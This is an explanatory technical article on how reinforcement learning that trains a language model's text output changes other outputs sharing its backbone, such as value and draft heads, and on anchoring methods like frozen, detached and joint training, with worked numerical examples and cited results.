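# Preserving a network's other outputs while reinforcement learning trains one of them

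## Shared backbones, heads and reinforcement learning

Many neural networks compute several outputs from one shared set of layers. A language model can generate text, guess a few words ahead and estimate how well its current answer will score. A robot controller can describe a scene and choose a movement. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward usually measures only one of the outputs, but training changes weights that the others also depend on, so those outputs can shift or deteriorate. An anchor is any extra loss, penalty or data that engineers add to prevent this.

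### Three heads on one backbone

The shared layers form the backbone. In a language model, the backbone is a transformer, a stack of layers that processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes a hidden state, a vector of numbers, for each token. In Llama-3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries. A head is a small set of weights that turns the hidden state into one output. The same backbone can do quite different jobs with different heads (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*).

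The running case from here on is a language model with three heads. Its text head multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p = softmax(W·h + b)

The value head is far smaller. It multiplies h by a single vector of weights and adds a constant, V = w·h + c. The result is an estimate of the reward the answer will eventually earn.

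The draft head speeds up text generation. A language model normally runs its whole backbone once per token, and *GrowMTP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating answers this way takes up 70 to 90% of each RL training step. A draft head uses a hidden state the backbone has already computed to guess the next K tokens with little extra compute. The main model then checks all K in one pass. It accepts a drafted token d with probability min(1, p(d)/q(d)), where p is the text head's probability and q is the draft head's, and draws a replacement at the first rejection. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as if the main model had written it token by token, so a bad draft head slows generation without reducing quality. The acceptance length is the average number of tokens committed per cycle, and it ranges from 1 (every draft fails) to K + 1.

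*Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) describes multi-token prediction with a chain of draft heads, each of which takes the hidden state of the one before it, while He and colleagues apply a single head repeatedly. According to *AngelSpec* (2026), a growing number of production model families have adopted multi-token prediction training.

For large language models, putting the value head on the same backbone is a simplification. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the value function as an additional copy of the model. *T1* (2026), for instance, pairs a policy of 122 billion parameters with a second network of the same size that has a value head in place of the text head. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) explains that using separate networks keeps updates to the value function from partly destroying the pretrained model early in training.

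Sharing a backbone is common elsewhere, especially in RL from images. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that what the network learns for one objective can then help the other, but the gradients may differ in scale and direction. Some recent agents share the hidden state but block the value head's gradient before it reaches the backbone, including the navigation system in *ADAPT* (2026) and the language-model agent in *How Much, Then Where* (2026).

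### From a known answer to a gradient

Supervised training needs a known right answer. Suppose the text so far is "The opposite of hot is" and the text head gives the right answer, "cold", a probability of 0.6. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. At a probability of 0.9, it would be 0.11. For a value head, the usual loss is the squared error, so an estimate of 0.7 for an answer that later receives a reward of 1 gives a loss of 0.09.

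The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for every weight in the network. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights:

θ ← θ − η∇L

where θ stands for all the weights and η for the step size. Software computes the gradient backwards from the loss, through the head and then into the backbone. For the text head, the part that arrives at the hidden state is Wᵀ(p − y), where y has a 1 for the right token and a 0 for every other. The backbone's weights then change so as to push h in the opposite direction. Neither the value head's weights nor the draft head's appear in that expression, so the update takes no account of what the push does to their outputs.

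### One step of reinforcement learning

RL trains the model with a score instead of a known answer. The model being trained is usually called the policy, written π. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. In each training step, the policy first answers a batch of questions by sampling from those probabilities. A program that checks the result, or another model that has learned human preferences, then scores each answer. The training code uses the scores to compute advantages, which measure how much better a token or an answer did than expected. It then adjusts the weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

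The weights move along the average of A·∇ln π(token | text so far) over the sampled tokens, where A is the advantage. If A were always 1, this would be the supervised update with the model's own answers in place of the correct ones. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes supervised fine-tuning and several RL methods as one formula, with different data and a different multiplier on the gradient.

Two algorithms dominate the work on language models, and they differ mainly in how they define the expected reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), uses a value estimate, V. Suppose V is 0.8 before a token and 0.2 after it, perhaps because the token is an arithmetic mistake. In the simplest version, with no reward until the end of the answer, that token's advantage is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while neighbouring tokens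 may have advantages close to zero. PPO can therefore assign credit and blame to individual tokens if the value estimate is accurate enough.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does not use a value estimate. The policy answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Every token of the right answer then gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token of the wrong ones gets −0.58. If all four answers are right, every reward equals the average and the question contributes nothing. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question; He and colleagues used 8.

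GRPO saves memory by omitting PPO's value function, which is typically another model of comparable size to the policy. It also avoids having to learn an accurate value for every token, which is hard when the score arrives only at the last one. Lambert adds that researchers have not settled how best to learn a value function from a language model's backbone.

Both algorithms limit how far one batch of answers can move the policy. They clip the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled, often to between 0.8 and 1.2. A token with a positive advantage that started at 0.30 gets no further push once it passes 0.36. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. However, clipping does not keep the policy close to the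 original model, because the ratio only compares it with the policy that produced the latest batch. Over hundreds of batches, small changes can add up to a large one.

The choice of algorithm also determines which gradients reach a shared backbone. In PPO, Schulman and colleagues combine the policy's objective and the value head's squared error into one loss, so both change the backbone unless the value gradient is blocked. GRPO has only the policy's objective, so a value head left over from earlier training would not be corrected as the backbone changed.

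### What the reward leaves out

In the running case, the rewarded output is the text head's answers to questions like those used in training. The draft head and the value head may have losses of their own, but their outputs are unrewarded because the reward does not measure how many drafted tokens pass the check or how accurate the value estimate is.

Other skills of the text head are unrewarded too. If the reward covers only mathematics, then translation, programming and politeness all depend on the same backbone and head without contributing to the score. Training one skill can greatly weaken another, as an example from supervised training in *DeepSeekMath* shows. A model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained on 400 billion tokens of code and then on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. Its score on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, was 12.2% before either stage, 25.0% after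 the code and 12.2% again after the mathematics. During the mathematics stage, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 25.0% to 36.2%.

An unrewarded output can also lie outside the network. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to hidden states to find out what information they carry. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports that such internal states hold enough information to estimate how well the policy will do. An embedding is a hidden state that another program stores and uses unchanged, for example to search for similar documents. Readouts like these fit the backbone as it was when they were built. The training run contains no loss for them, and the people running it may not know they exist.

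### Measuring change

For outputs that are probabilities, the standard measure of change is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

A KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for its divergence from a reference model, depends on which distribution comes first in the divergence. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, "yes" and "no", and that the model gave each a probability of 0.5 before RL and now gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With the trained model's distribution first, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. With the original distribution first, it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. If further training moves the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the gap widens, with divergences of 0.64 and 1.61. If the probability of "no" falls to 0, the divergence is only 0.69 with the trained distribution first but infinite with the original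 first. *DeepSeekMath* puts the trained distribution first.

A large divergence is evidence of drift, which is any unintended change in an unrewarded output or in the hidden states. It does not by itself show forgetting, which is a loss of performance, because drift can also improve unrewarded outputs. After RL on questions related to two English-language mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath* improved from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese-language benchmark whose questions were not part of that training.

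A head's performance can also fall when its output doesn't change. In the "yes" and "no" example, say the draft head initially matches the text head exactly, at 0.5 each. RL then moves the text head to 0.9 and 0.1, while the draft head's probabilities stay the same. The chance that the main model accepts a draft is the sum, over tokens, of the smaller of the two probabilities, so it drops from 1 to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A value head has the same problem. If the policy goes from solving a quarter of the questions to solving three quarters, estimates that were right at the start become wrong. Anchoring these heads to their old outputs would therefore preserve outputs that are no longer accurate, though staying the same may be enough for a skill that the model already performs well.

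Whether an anchor preserves the output, in whichever of those senses matters, is a separate question from whether it preserves the representation behind the output, meaning the hidden states and what other heads and readouts can get from them. Suppose training doubles every hidden state in the running case and halves every entry of W. The product W·h is unchanged, so the text probabilities are identical and their KL divergence from the original is zero. But a value head with its old weights now gives twice its former estimate, apart from its constant term, and a probe fitted before training receives inputs of the wrong size. Real training is unlikely to produce such a tidy change, but a KL penalty on the text would not discourage it.

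## How training one output changes the others

How much a small RL step changes an unrewarded output depends on how far that output's gradient points the same way as the reward's.

### The first-order effect

Let J be the expected reward, g_R its gradient, and f some other number the network computes, such as the value estimate for one particular answer. A plain RL step takes the weights from θ to θ + ηg_R. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats f as a straight line over the length of the step, gives

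f(θ + ηg_R) − f(θ) = η ∇f·g_R + O(η²)

The dot is the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. The remainder O(η²) shrinks with the square of the step size. For example, with three weights, g_R might be (2, −1, 0) and ∇f might be (1, 3, 5). The inner product is 2 − 3 + 0 = −1, so a step of size 0.01 lowers f by about 0.01.

The third weight in that example strongly affects f but contributes nothing to the change in f, because its reward gradient is zero. The value head's weights also have zero reward gradient when the reward measures only text. The text head's weights do receive a reward gradient, but the value estimate doesn't depend on them. Training on the reward can therefore change the value estimate only through the backbone. It can change another skill of the text head, such as translation, through both the backbone and the text head's weights.

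An output gets worse when its loss L rises. Let g_A = −∇L be the direction that improves the output, and let g_R be the gradient of the reward. A small RL step η g_R changes the loss by about −η g_A·g_R, so the loss rises if the inner product is negative. Because the inner product is symmetric, an equally small step along g_A would then lower the reward.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues tested the prediction in supervised training (*Collaborative Parameter Learning*, 2026). They trained models on benchmark questions the models had got wrong, then counted how many previously correct answers the models lost. They compared the most negative third of the correct answers that had a negative inner product with the least negative third. On the MMLU exam, Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, lost 48.9% of the most negative third and 1.4% of the least negative third. The gap was wide in most of the 20 combinations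 of model and benchmark, but LLaMA3.2 3B showed almost none on medical questions (12.6% against 11.1%).

The inner product is a sum with one term per weight, so one experiment intervened on it directly by updating only the weights whose terms were not negative. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned 168 new MMLU answers, the same number as with ordinary training, and forgot none, compared with 188 under ordinary training. This is good evidence that the first-order term causes much of the forgetting. However, the method had access to every answer it was supposed to protect, and an RL run rarely has a list of those answers.

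In RL, the gradients of different tasks often agree. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on ten algorithmic puzzles, one after another, and measured the cosine between the puzzles' gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths and runs from −1 to 1. The cosine averaged 0.345 and was positive for 82.2% of pairs. Across five task sequences, including three with images, training on later tasks lowered scores on earlier ones by only 2.47 percentage points on average. But the tasks within each sequence were related and all used the text head, so their gradients may agree more than those of, say, a mathematics reward and a value head.

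The formula describes one step, but a training run has hundreds or thousands. Both gradients change along the way, so an output that improves early on can get worse later. Most runs also use the Adam optimizer, which rescales each entry of the gradient, so the exact first-order change is the inner product of ∇f with the step Adam takes. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) describes removing the first-order term by subtracting from each update the part that lies along stored gradients of earlier tasks. The paper notes that a change of order η² remains and that the guarantee covers only tasks whose gradients the stored ones can represent.

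### From one context to another

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) collects these inner products for every pair of inputs. It shows how rewarding a token in one context changes the model's outputs in another. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives the NTK for RL on a text head.

Suppose the policy samples token y in context x′ and the token gets advantage A. Let p′ be the policy's probabilities in that context, and let e_y be a vector with a 1 for the sampled token and a 0 for every other. The text head's scores in another context x, before the softmax, then change by approximately

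Δz(x) ≈ ηA·K(x, x′)(e_y − p′)

A full step adds up such terms over all the sampled tokens. The kernel K has two parts:

K(x, x′) = (h(x)·h(x′)) I + W M(x, x′) Wᵀ

The part with the identity matrix I comes from changing the text head's weights W. It depends only on how similar the two hidden states are. Tomihari shows that if their inner product is positive, this part pushes a rewarded token up more than any other token, whatever the second context is about. Hidden states tend to point in similar directions, with average cosines of 0.61 and 0.66 in the two models Tomihari measured. A reward for mathematics can therefore affect unrelated text even if training changes only the text head.

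The other part comes from changing the backbone. The matrix M(x, x′) is the product of the derivatives of the hidden states h(x) and h(x′) with respect to the backbone's weights. It describes how h(x) moves when a weight update is meant to change h(x′).

For a value head with weights w, only the backbone part remains, and the same expansion gives

ΔV(x) ≈ ηA·wᵀM(x, x′)Wᵀ(e_y − p′)

Here Wᵀ(e_y − p′) is the direction in which the reward pushes the hidden state at x′ if A is positive. Multiplying it by M gives the movement of the hidden state at x, and the value estimate changes by the part of that movement along w. If M is close to a multiple of the identity, the drift depends on the angle between w and the push.

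*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes the same geometry in a simplified model. The hidden state is a sum of feature vectors, each representing one property of the input, and the features are trained together with a new linear readout. Training moves every active feature along the direction of the new readout, so an old readout's output drifts unless the two readouts are at right angles. The more readouts training uses, the fewer directions are at right angles to all of them. A language model's text head typically has many more rows than the hidden state has entries, so text training may be able to disturb every direction.

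The kernel does not determine in advance whether an effect will be good or bad. *TraPO* (2025) uses a version of the kernel for whole answers to analyse how a GRPO step on one question changes the probability of an answer to another. Its conclusion that the effect is positive depends on the assumption that correct answers to similar questions have aligned gradients. The kernel also changes as the network trains, so its value at the start of a run can't predict the outcome hundreds of steps later.

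### Two causes of error in a frozen head

A head that stays unchanged during RL can become inaccurate because its input features move or because its correct answer moves. Suppose the head computes w·h + c and the correct answer is y. Its error then changes by

Δ(error) = w·Δh − Δy

In the earlier example, the value head's estimate of 0.25 goes out of date when the policy improves and solves three quarters of the questions. If feature movement has meanwhile raised the estimate to 0.35, the error is 0.35 − 0.75 = −0.40. The better policy contributed −0.50 to this error and feature movement contributed +0.10, so here feature movement made the error smaller.

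Training one output can increase another output's error by changing its correct answer or by changing the hidden states its head reads. Engineers can separate these two causes by keeping a copy of the original backbone. They first run the old head on the old hidden states and compare the result with the new correct answer, which measures the error from the changed answer alone. They then run the same head on the new hidden states, and the difference in error is the effect of the changed hidden states.

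A draft head's target is the policy's own distribution over tokens, so the target changes whenever the policy does. He and colleagues show that if the draft head's probabilities stay fixed, the chance that the policy accepts a draft can fall by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new policies. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. In the earlier "yes" and "no" example, the distance is 0.4, and acceptance falls by exactly that much, from 1 to 0.6.

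Several drafts in a row are more sensitive than a single draft, because the first rejection discards every draft after it. For K drafts, the expected number accepted can fall by up to K(K + 1)/2 times the largest average distance at any position, or 15 times that distance for five drafts. He and colleagues derived this bound for a head one training step behind the policy, but it also holds for a head many steps behind. In their runs, the policy's KL divergence from a fixed reference model stayed below 0.007 per token. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance was then at most about 0.06. A draft head whose output matched the reference exactly would therefore have lost at most six percentage points of acceptance at an average position. Feature movement could add to that loss, because it changes the draft head's output even when the head's weights are frozen.

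*Breaking Entropy Bounds* splits the loss of acceptance differently, by fitting a line between acceptance length and the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over tokens. Any change that the line doesn't explain counts as mismatch. Under the acceptance rule used here, the mismatch was close to zero for heads trained with cross-entropy. This doesn't show that the features stayed still, because a change in entropy already changes the correct answer, and the mismatch combines feature movement with every other change in the policy.

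The damage from feature movement is not always permanent. Masip and colleagues distinguish a readout that no longer lines up with its features from features that have faded or come to overlap with others. Refitting the readout can realign it with the features, but it can't recover information that the hidden state no longer represents clearly. A common test is to freeze the backbone and fit a new linear probe to the hidden states. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) ran this test on image classifiers that had learned tasks in sequence, and found that the features often still separated the old classes after the output head had stopped doing so. Refitting also works when the correct answer has changed, as long as the hidden state contains enough information to predict the new one.

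### Frozen, detached and joint training

Anchors that take the form of a loss fit one general objective:

L = L_RL + λL_anchor

L_RL is the loss whose gradient is −g_R, so lowering it raises the expected reward. λ is the coefficient on the anchor loss, which could be a value head's squared error, a draft head's cross-entropy or a KL divergence from earlier outputs. The three ways of training an unrewarded head differ in which weights the anchor loss's gradient reaches.

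In frozen training, the heads for the other outputs keep their old weights, but RL still changes the backbone beneath them, so those outputs can drift.

Detached training computes the head's output as usual but treats the hidden state as a constant during backpropagation. The gradient reaches the head but stops at the hidden state, so the backbone receives the same gradient as it would without the anchor. With plain gradient descent, λ only rescales the head's step size. *ADAPT* detaches its value head because the value loss can interfere with the policy, particularly while the head is still adjusting to the scale of the rewards. A detached value head can still send the policy in the wrong direction if its estimates are poor, because PPO uses them to compute advantages. A detached draft head doesn't affect the policy this way because it has no such role in the reward.

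In joint training, the gradient reaches both the head and the backbone. The backbone now moves along g_R + λg_A, where g_A is the direction in the backbone's weights that lowers the anchor loss. To first order, the effects of one step are:

ΔJ ≈ η(‖g_R‖² + λ g_R·g_A)

ΔL_anchor ≈ −η(λ‖g_A‖² + g_R·g_A)

If the two objectives' gradients agree on the backbone, updating it improves both. If they conflict, each objective improves less than it would alone, and λ determines how much less. The head's own update can also lower the anchor loss.

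An anchor loss can therefore rise even though training is trying to lower it. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, studied RL with an extra loss that pulls the policy's token probabilities towards those of a teacher, a frozen copy of the model that sees the correct answer. Both losses use the text head, so there is no separate head to adapt. In the notation above, their condition for the extra loss to rise is

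cos(g_R, g_A) < −λ/κ, where κ = ‖g_R‖/‖g_A‖

With λ = 1 and a reward gradient 100 times as long as the anchor's, a small training step raises the anchor loss if the cosine between the two gradients is below −0.01. Jiang and colleagues measured length ratios as high as 13,000. In one of their runs, on grade-school mathematics questions, the teacher loss went up even though it was part of the objective. The two losses also pulled in opposing directions at about 40% of token positions, a conflict that the overall cosine can hide.

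Gradients can also neither agree nor conflict. Wang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training of Multi-Token Prediction in Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Coefficient Calibration*, argue that this is the usual case for RL and a draft head's cross-entropy. GRPO's advantages average to zero, so RL makes some sampled tokens more likely and others less likely, while cross-entropy makes all of them more likely. If the advantages are unrelated to the size of the tokens' gradients, the agreements and conflicts cancel out. The derivation simplifies by using the text head's gradients in place of the draft head's, but the measured correlation was also close to zero. A joint draft loss then has almost no first-order effect on the reward, though its second-order effect still lowers the reward.

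### An example in two dimensions

Restoring an output is different from restoring the hidden state, even in a network whose hidden state has only two numbers. Suppose the state for one input is (1, 1). The text head has weights (1, 0), so its score is 1. A scalar head, such as a value head, has weights (0.6, 0.8) and outputs 1.4. A third readout, perhaps a probe not included in the training, has weights (0, 1) and outputs 1.

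RL raises the text score to 1.5 by moving the state to (1.5, 1). The inner product of the text and scalar weights is 0.6, so the scalar output rises by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, from 1.4 to 1.7. We assume that 1.4 is still the correct answer, so feature movement is the only cause of error.

| | Hidden state | Distance from start | Text score | Scalar output | Third readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
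| Frozen head | (1.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Detached refit | (1.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Joint anchor | (1.5, 0.625) | 0.625 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.625 |

A detached refit can change the scalar head's weights to (0.4, 0.8), so its output is again 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. This corrects the head without changing the hidden state that RL produced.

A joint anchor can keep the scalar head's weights and move the state instead. To preserve the text score, the state's first number has to stay at 1.5. The second must then satisfy 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8s = 1.4, which gives s = 0.625. Both trained outputs now have their intended values, but the state has moved 0.625 from its start instead of 0.5. In correcting the scalar head's drift, the anchor has also lowered the third readout from 1 to 0.625, although RL alone had left it unchanged.

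The angle α between the two heads' weights determines the extra movement. RL took the shortest route to a text score of 1.5. Any route that also holds the scalar output constant must be at least 0.5/sin α long, and adding dimensions would not lower this minimum. Here cos α is 0.6 and sin α is 0.8, so the minimum is 0.625.

A joint anchor could also reduce the movement if some loss of reward were acceptable. Moving the state back from (1.5, 1) to (1.32, 0.76) along the scalar head's direction returns the scalar output to 1.4 and leaves the state only 0.4 from its starting point, but it lowers the text score to 1.32.

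The example shows only that this can happen in a network. It has one input and linear heads, and its RL step moves the hidden state only in directions that increase the reward. In a real network, RL may also move the hidden state in directions that don't increase the reward, and an anchor that suppresses some of that movement could leave the state closer to where it began.

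## Draft heads in language models: frozen, detached and joint training

Draft heads are convenient to study because RL runs use them to generate answers, so the training software can record how many drafts pass at every step. The head's accuracy also affects how long the run takes, though how much depends on the share of each training step spent on generation. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured this share in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* and found 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with longer reasoning, well below the 90% seen elsewhere. Doubling the speed of generation would make a step about 1.3 times as fast if the share is 49%, and 1.8 times as fast if it is 90%.

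### How acceptance compounds over several drafts

Multi-token prediction began as a way to improve the backbone during pretraining, because predicting several tokens ahead gives the model more to learn from each position in the text. The extra heads also turned out to be useful for speculative decoding, in which they draft tokens and the model checks them.

In the three models that He and colleagues studied, the draft head is a single transformer layer. It combines a hidden state with the input vector of the latest token, then uses the text head's matrix W to turn the result into probabilities. Freezing the draft head fixes only its own layer, because RL still changes the hidden state and W. The change in W may even help, since it can make a rewarded token more probable in both the drafts and the policy.

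The chance α that a draft passes is one minus the total variation distance (TV) between the head's distribution and the policy's, because the smaller of any two numbers is half of their sum minus half of their difference:

α = Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)| = 1 − TV(p, q)

If α₁ is the chance that the first draft passes, and each later α is the chance that a draft passes once all those before it have passed, the acceptance length is

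τ = 1 + α₁ + α₁α₂ + … + α₁α₂⋯α_K

The 1 is the token that the main model supplies in every cycle. A drop in α₁ reduces every term after the 1, while a drop in α_K reduces only the last.

Galron, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Tail-Augmented Speculative Drafting with Hidden State Mixing and Gradient Detach*, measured acceptance rates of 84%, 63% and 45% at the first three draft positions for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model. With three drafted tokens per cycle, those rates would give an average of 1 + 0.84 + 0.53 + 0.24 = 2.61 tokens per cycle. Drafting seven tokens raised the measured average only to 2.77.

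Much of this decline can occur without any RL. A head that drafts several tokens in a row takes its own earlier outputs as input, which may differ from the inputs it was trained on. In a pretraining experiment, Galron and colleagues compared two setups. One used two separately trained modules and reused the second for all later drafts, while the other used a single module trained on its own output. The single module raised acceptance at the third position from 51.8% to 80.2%, and at the sixth from 13.6% to 74.8%. A low acceptance rate at late positions is therefore weak evidence that RL has damaged a head, and it is more useful to compare the same head's rates before and after RL.

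### What a frozen head loses during RL

The Qwen team at Alibaba made that comparison in *Breaking Entropy Bounds*, which presents a method called Bebop. They trained two versions of their Plus model on SWE-bench, a set of tasks in which a model fixes problems in real software projects. During RL, acceptance fell by 1.2% at the first draft position, 2.6% at the second and 3.5% at the third.

These losses compound but are still modest. If the three rates started at 85%, 75% and 65% and fell by 1.2, 2.6 and 3.5 percentage points, the acceptance length would drop from 2.90 to 2.82, and each cycle would produce about 3% fewer tokens.

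The paper attributes most of the loss to the policy's rising entropy. The effect is easiest to see in systems that draft greedily, which always propose the head's most probable token and accept that token with the probability the policy gives it. If the policy gives "cold" a probability of 0.6, the system accepts the draft "cold" 60% of the time. If RL lowers that probability to 0.5, acceptance falls to 50%, even though the head is no worse at choosing the most likely token.

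When the system instead samples drafts from the head's distribution, a perfect head would have every draft accepted at any entropy. Real heads make small errors, and the Qwen team argues that training with cross-entropy leaves errors of similar size on all the plausible tokens. An error of 0.01 on each of 4 tokens gives a total variation distance of 0.02, while the same error on each of 40 tokens gives 0.2, so acceptance falls as more tokens become plausible.

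Bebop replaces cross-entropy with a loss that directly measures the expected number of accepted drafts:

L = 1 − (α₁ + α₁α₂ + … + α₁α₂⋯α_K)/K

This training treats the policy's probabilities as constants and keeps the backbone frozen. On a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the new loss raised average acceptance from 75.1% to 83.1% on software tasks and from 90.3% to 97.0% on multi-step tool-use tasks. On general conversation, which was outside the training data, the gain was only 2.3 percentage points.

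The new loss also made the heads much less sensitive to entropy. In later RL runs, acceptance length fell by about 1.68 tokens for each additional unit of entropy with heads trained on cross-entropy, but by only 0.06 with heads trained on the new loss. The Qwen team concludes that training the head before RL is enough. Updating a well-trained head during RL brought no significant improvement, and updating it with cross-entropy undid part of the benefit.

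The claim that entropy matters more than a stale head rests partly on the fitted line described earlier, which the team estimated from the early part of each run. If entropy and the weights change together then, the estimated effect of entropy can include some of the damage from changing weights. The result also depends on the drafting method. With greedy drafting, mismatch did contribute to the loss, because a small change in probabilities can change the policy's most probable token.

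The tests of the heads themselves are stronger evidence. Heads trained with the new loss kept stable acceptance when frozen throughout RL, and further updates did not improve them. These runs used small learning rates (one or two millionths), and entropy stayed within the range covered by the head's training. The paper recommends training the head during RL if entropy moves well beyond that range.

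### Updating the head during RL

He and colleagues found a clear benefit from detached training. They trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics for 200 RL steps with three drafts per cycle. With its original head frozen, the acceptance length at the end of the run was 2.65. Detached updates with cross-entropy raised it to 3.18 and made generation 1.29 times as fast. The whole training step became only 1.09 times as fast, because updating the head also takes time.

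The detached head did not harm the policy. On AMC23, a set of competition problems outside the training data, the policy scored 84.7% with the detached head and 80.5% with the frozen one. In a similar run on programming, it scored 66.0% on LiveCodeBench with the detached head and 67.4% with the frozen one.

These gains do not necessarily mean that RL had damaged the frozen head. Its earlier training had prepared it for text of many kinds, while the run needed drafts of one policy's mathematical reasoning. Another of He and colleagues' experiments helps to separate adaptation to a subject from repair of a stale head. They gave Qwen3-4B, which has no draft head of its own, a new one in two ways:

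- For the offline version, they generated answers with the original policy, trained the head on them, and froze it for 500 RL steps.
- For the online version, they started with random weights and trained the head only during those 500 steps.

The offline head, which was never trained on the changing policy, did as well as the online head, which was updated after every step. This agrees with the Qwen team's result. The acceptance length was 2.92 for the offline head and 2.91 for the online one. The main difference was in compute. The offline route took 555 GPU-hours, including the head's training, while the online route took 503 and RL without a draft head took 804.

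Training a draft head on the current run can specialize it in that run's subject. The head trained online on mathematics reached an average acceptance length of 2.32 on unseen mathematics problems but only 1.45 on programming. The one trained on programming reached 2.20 on programming and 1.75 on mathematics. Both heads started from random weights, so they had no earlier skill to lose, but a general-purpose head could get worse at other subjects if engineers update it on only one. Detachment would not prevent this, because it protects only the backbone.

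*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a 397-billion-parameter scientific model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, holds, contrary to the Qwen team, that a fixed draft model becomes increasingly stale as the policy changes. The laboratory therefore updates its draft model at each RL step, using the current policy's probabilities and stopping the gradient at the policy. The loss combines KL divergence, which dominates while acceptance is low, with total variation distance, which dominates as acceptance rises. At an acceptance rate of 80%, the KL term has a weight of 0.09.

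Acceptance kept rising during the laboratory's large runs. Generation became about twice as fast, and the whole RL process 1.7 times as fast. However, rising acceptance under continual updates does not show that acceptance would have fallen with a frozen head, because the draft model could have been adapting to the training tasks, as in He and colleagues' runs.

Whether a head needs updates probably depends on how well it fits the task at the start and how far RL then moves the policy. The case for freezing is strongest when the head fits well and the policy changes little. If the head is weak or has had little training on the task, online updates can save more time than they take, even when RL causes little drift. For example, MiMo-7B-SFT came with a head intended to draft one token, which limited its acceptance length to 2 and gave 1.65 in practice. He et al. trained the head online to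 draft five tokens and reached 4.04. Drafting seven tokens raised this to 4.38, but the extra drafting and checking made the whole step slower than with five.

### Letting the draft loss reach the backbone

Joint training works well before RL. Galron and colleagues continued pretraining an NVIDIA Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens, either freezing the backbone and training only the draft head, or training both. Joint training raised acceptance at the first three positions from 75.3%, 61.0% and 42.6% to 84.1%, 74.9% and 56.8%. The hidden states evidently became more useful for drafting when the draft loss could change them.

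In RL, the same arrangement can damage the policy. Wang and colleagues explain this by extending the first-order formula for a joint anchor to include the size of the step. As before, g_R is the reward gradient, g_A is the direction that lowers the anchor loss, and λ is the anchor's coefficient. The derivation assumes that the reward gradient changes by at most C times the distance the weights move. For any small change d in the weights, the expected reward J then satisfies

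J(θ + d) ≥ J(θ) + g_R·d − (C/2)‖d‖²

Joint training takes the step d = η(g_R + λg_A). Its squared length is η²(‖g_R‖² + 2λ g_R·g_A + λ²‖g_A‖²). Substituting both expressions and collecting terms gives a lower bound on the improvement in the reward:

J(θ + d) − J(θ) ≥ η(1 − Cη/2)‖g_R‖² + ηλ(1 − Cη) g_R·g_A − (Cη²λ²/2)‖g_A‖²

Only the last two terms involve the anchor. The correlation term is positive if the two gradients agree. The penalty is never positive, whatever the gradients' directions, because the anchor's gradient lengthens the step, which moves the weights further from where the reward gradient was measured.

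With a draft head's cross-entropy, the correlation term is close to zero on average, as explained earlier, which leaves only the penalty.

Wang and colleagues also tried a policy loss, which trains the draft head with the same advantages as the text head. The head then learns to make tokens from good answers more probable and tokens from bad answers less so. The gradients should agree more often, and the anchor improves the bound as long as

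λ < 2(1 − Cη) g_R·g_A / (Cη‖g_A‖²)

The best coefficient is half of this limit. Suppose Cη is 0.1 and ‖g_A‖² is 4. If the inner product is 0.2, the limit is 0.9 and a coefficient of 0.1 helps. If the inner product later falls to 0.02, the limit falls to 0.09 and the same coefficient does harm.

Their method, optimal coefficient calibration, adjusts λ at each step in proportion to g_R·g_A/‖g_A‖². Computing the full gradients would make a step more than five times as slow, so the method estimates both quantities from changes in the tokens' log-probabilities, which adds almost no time.

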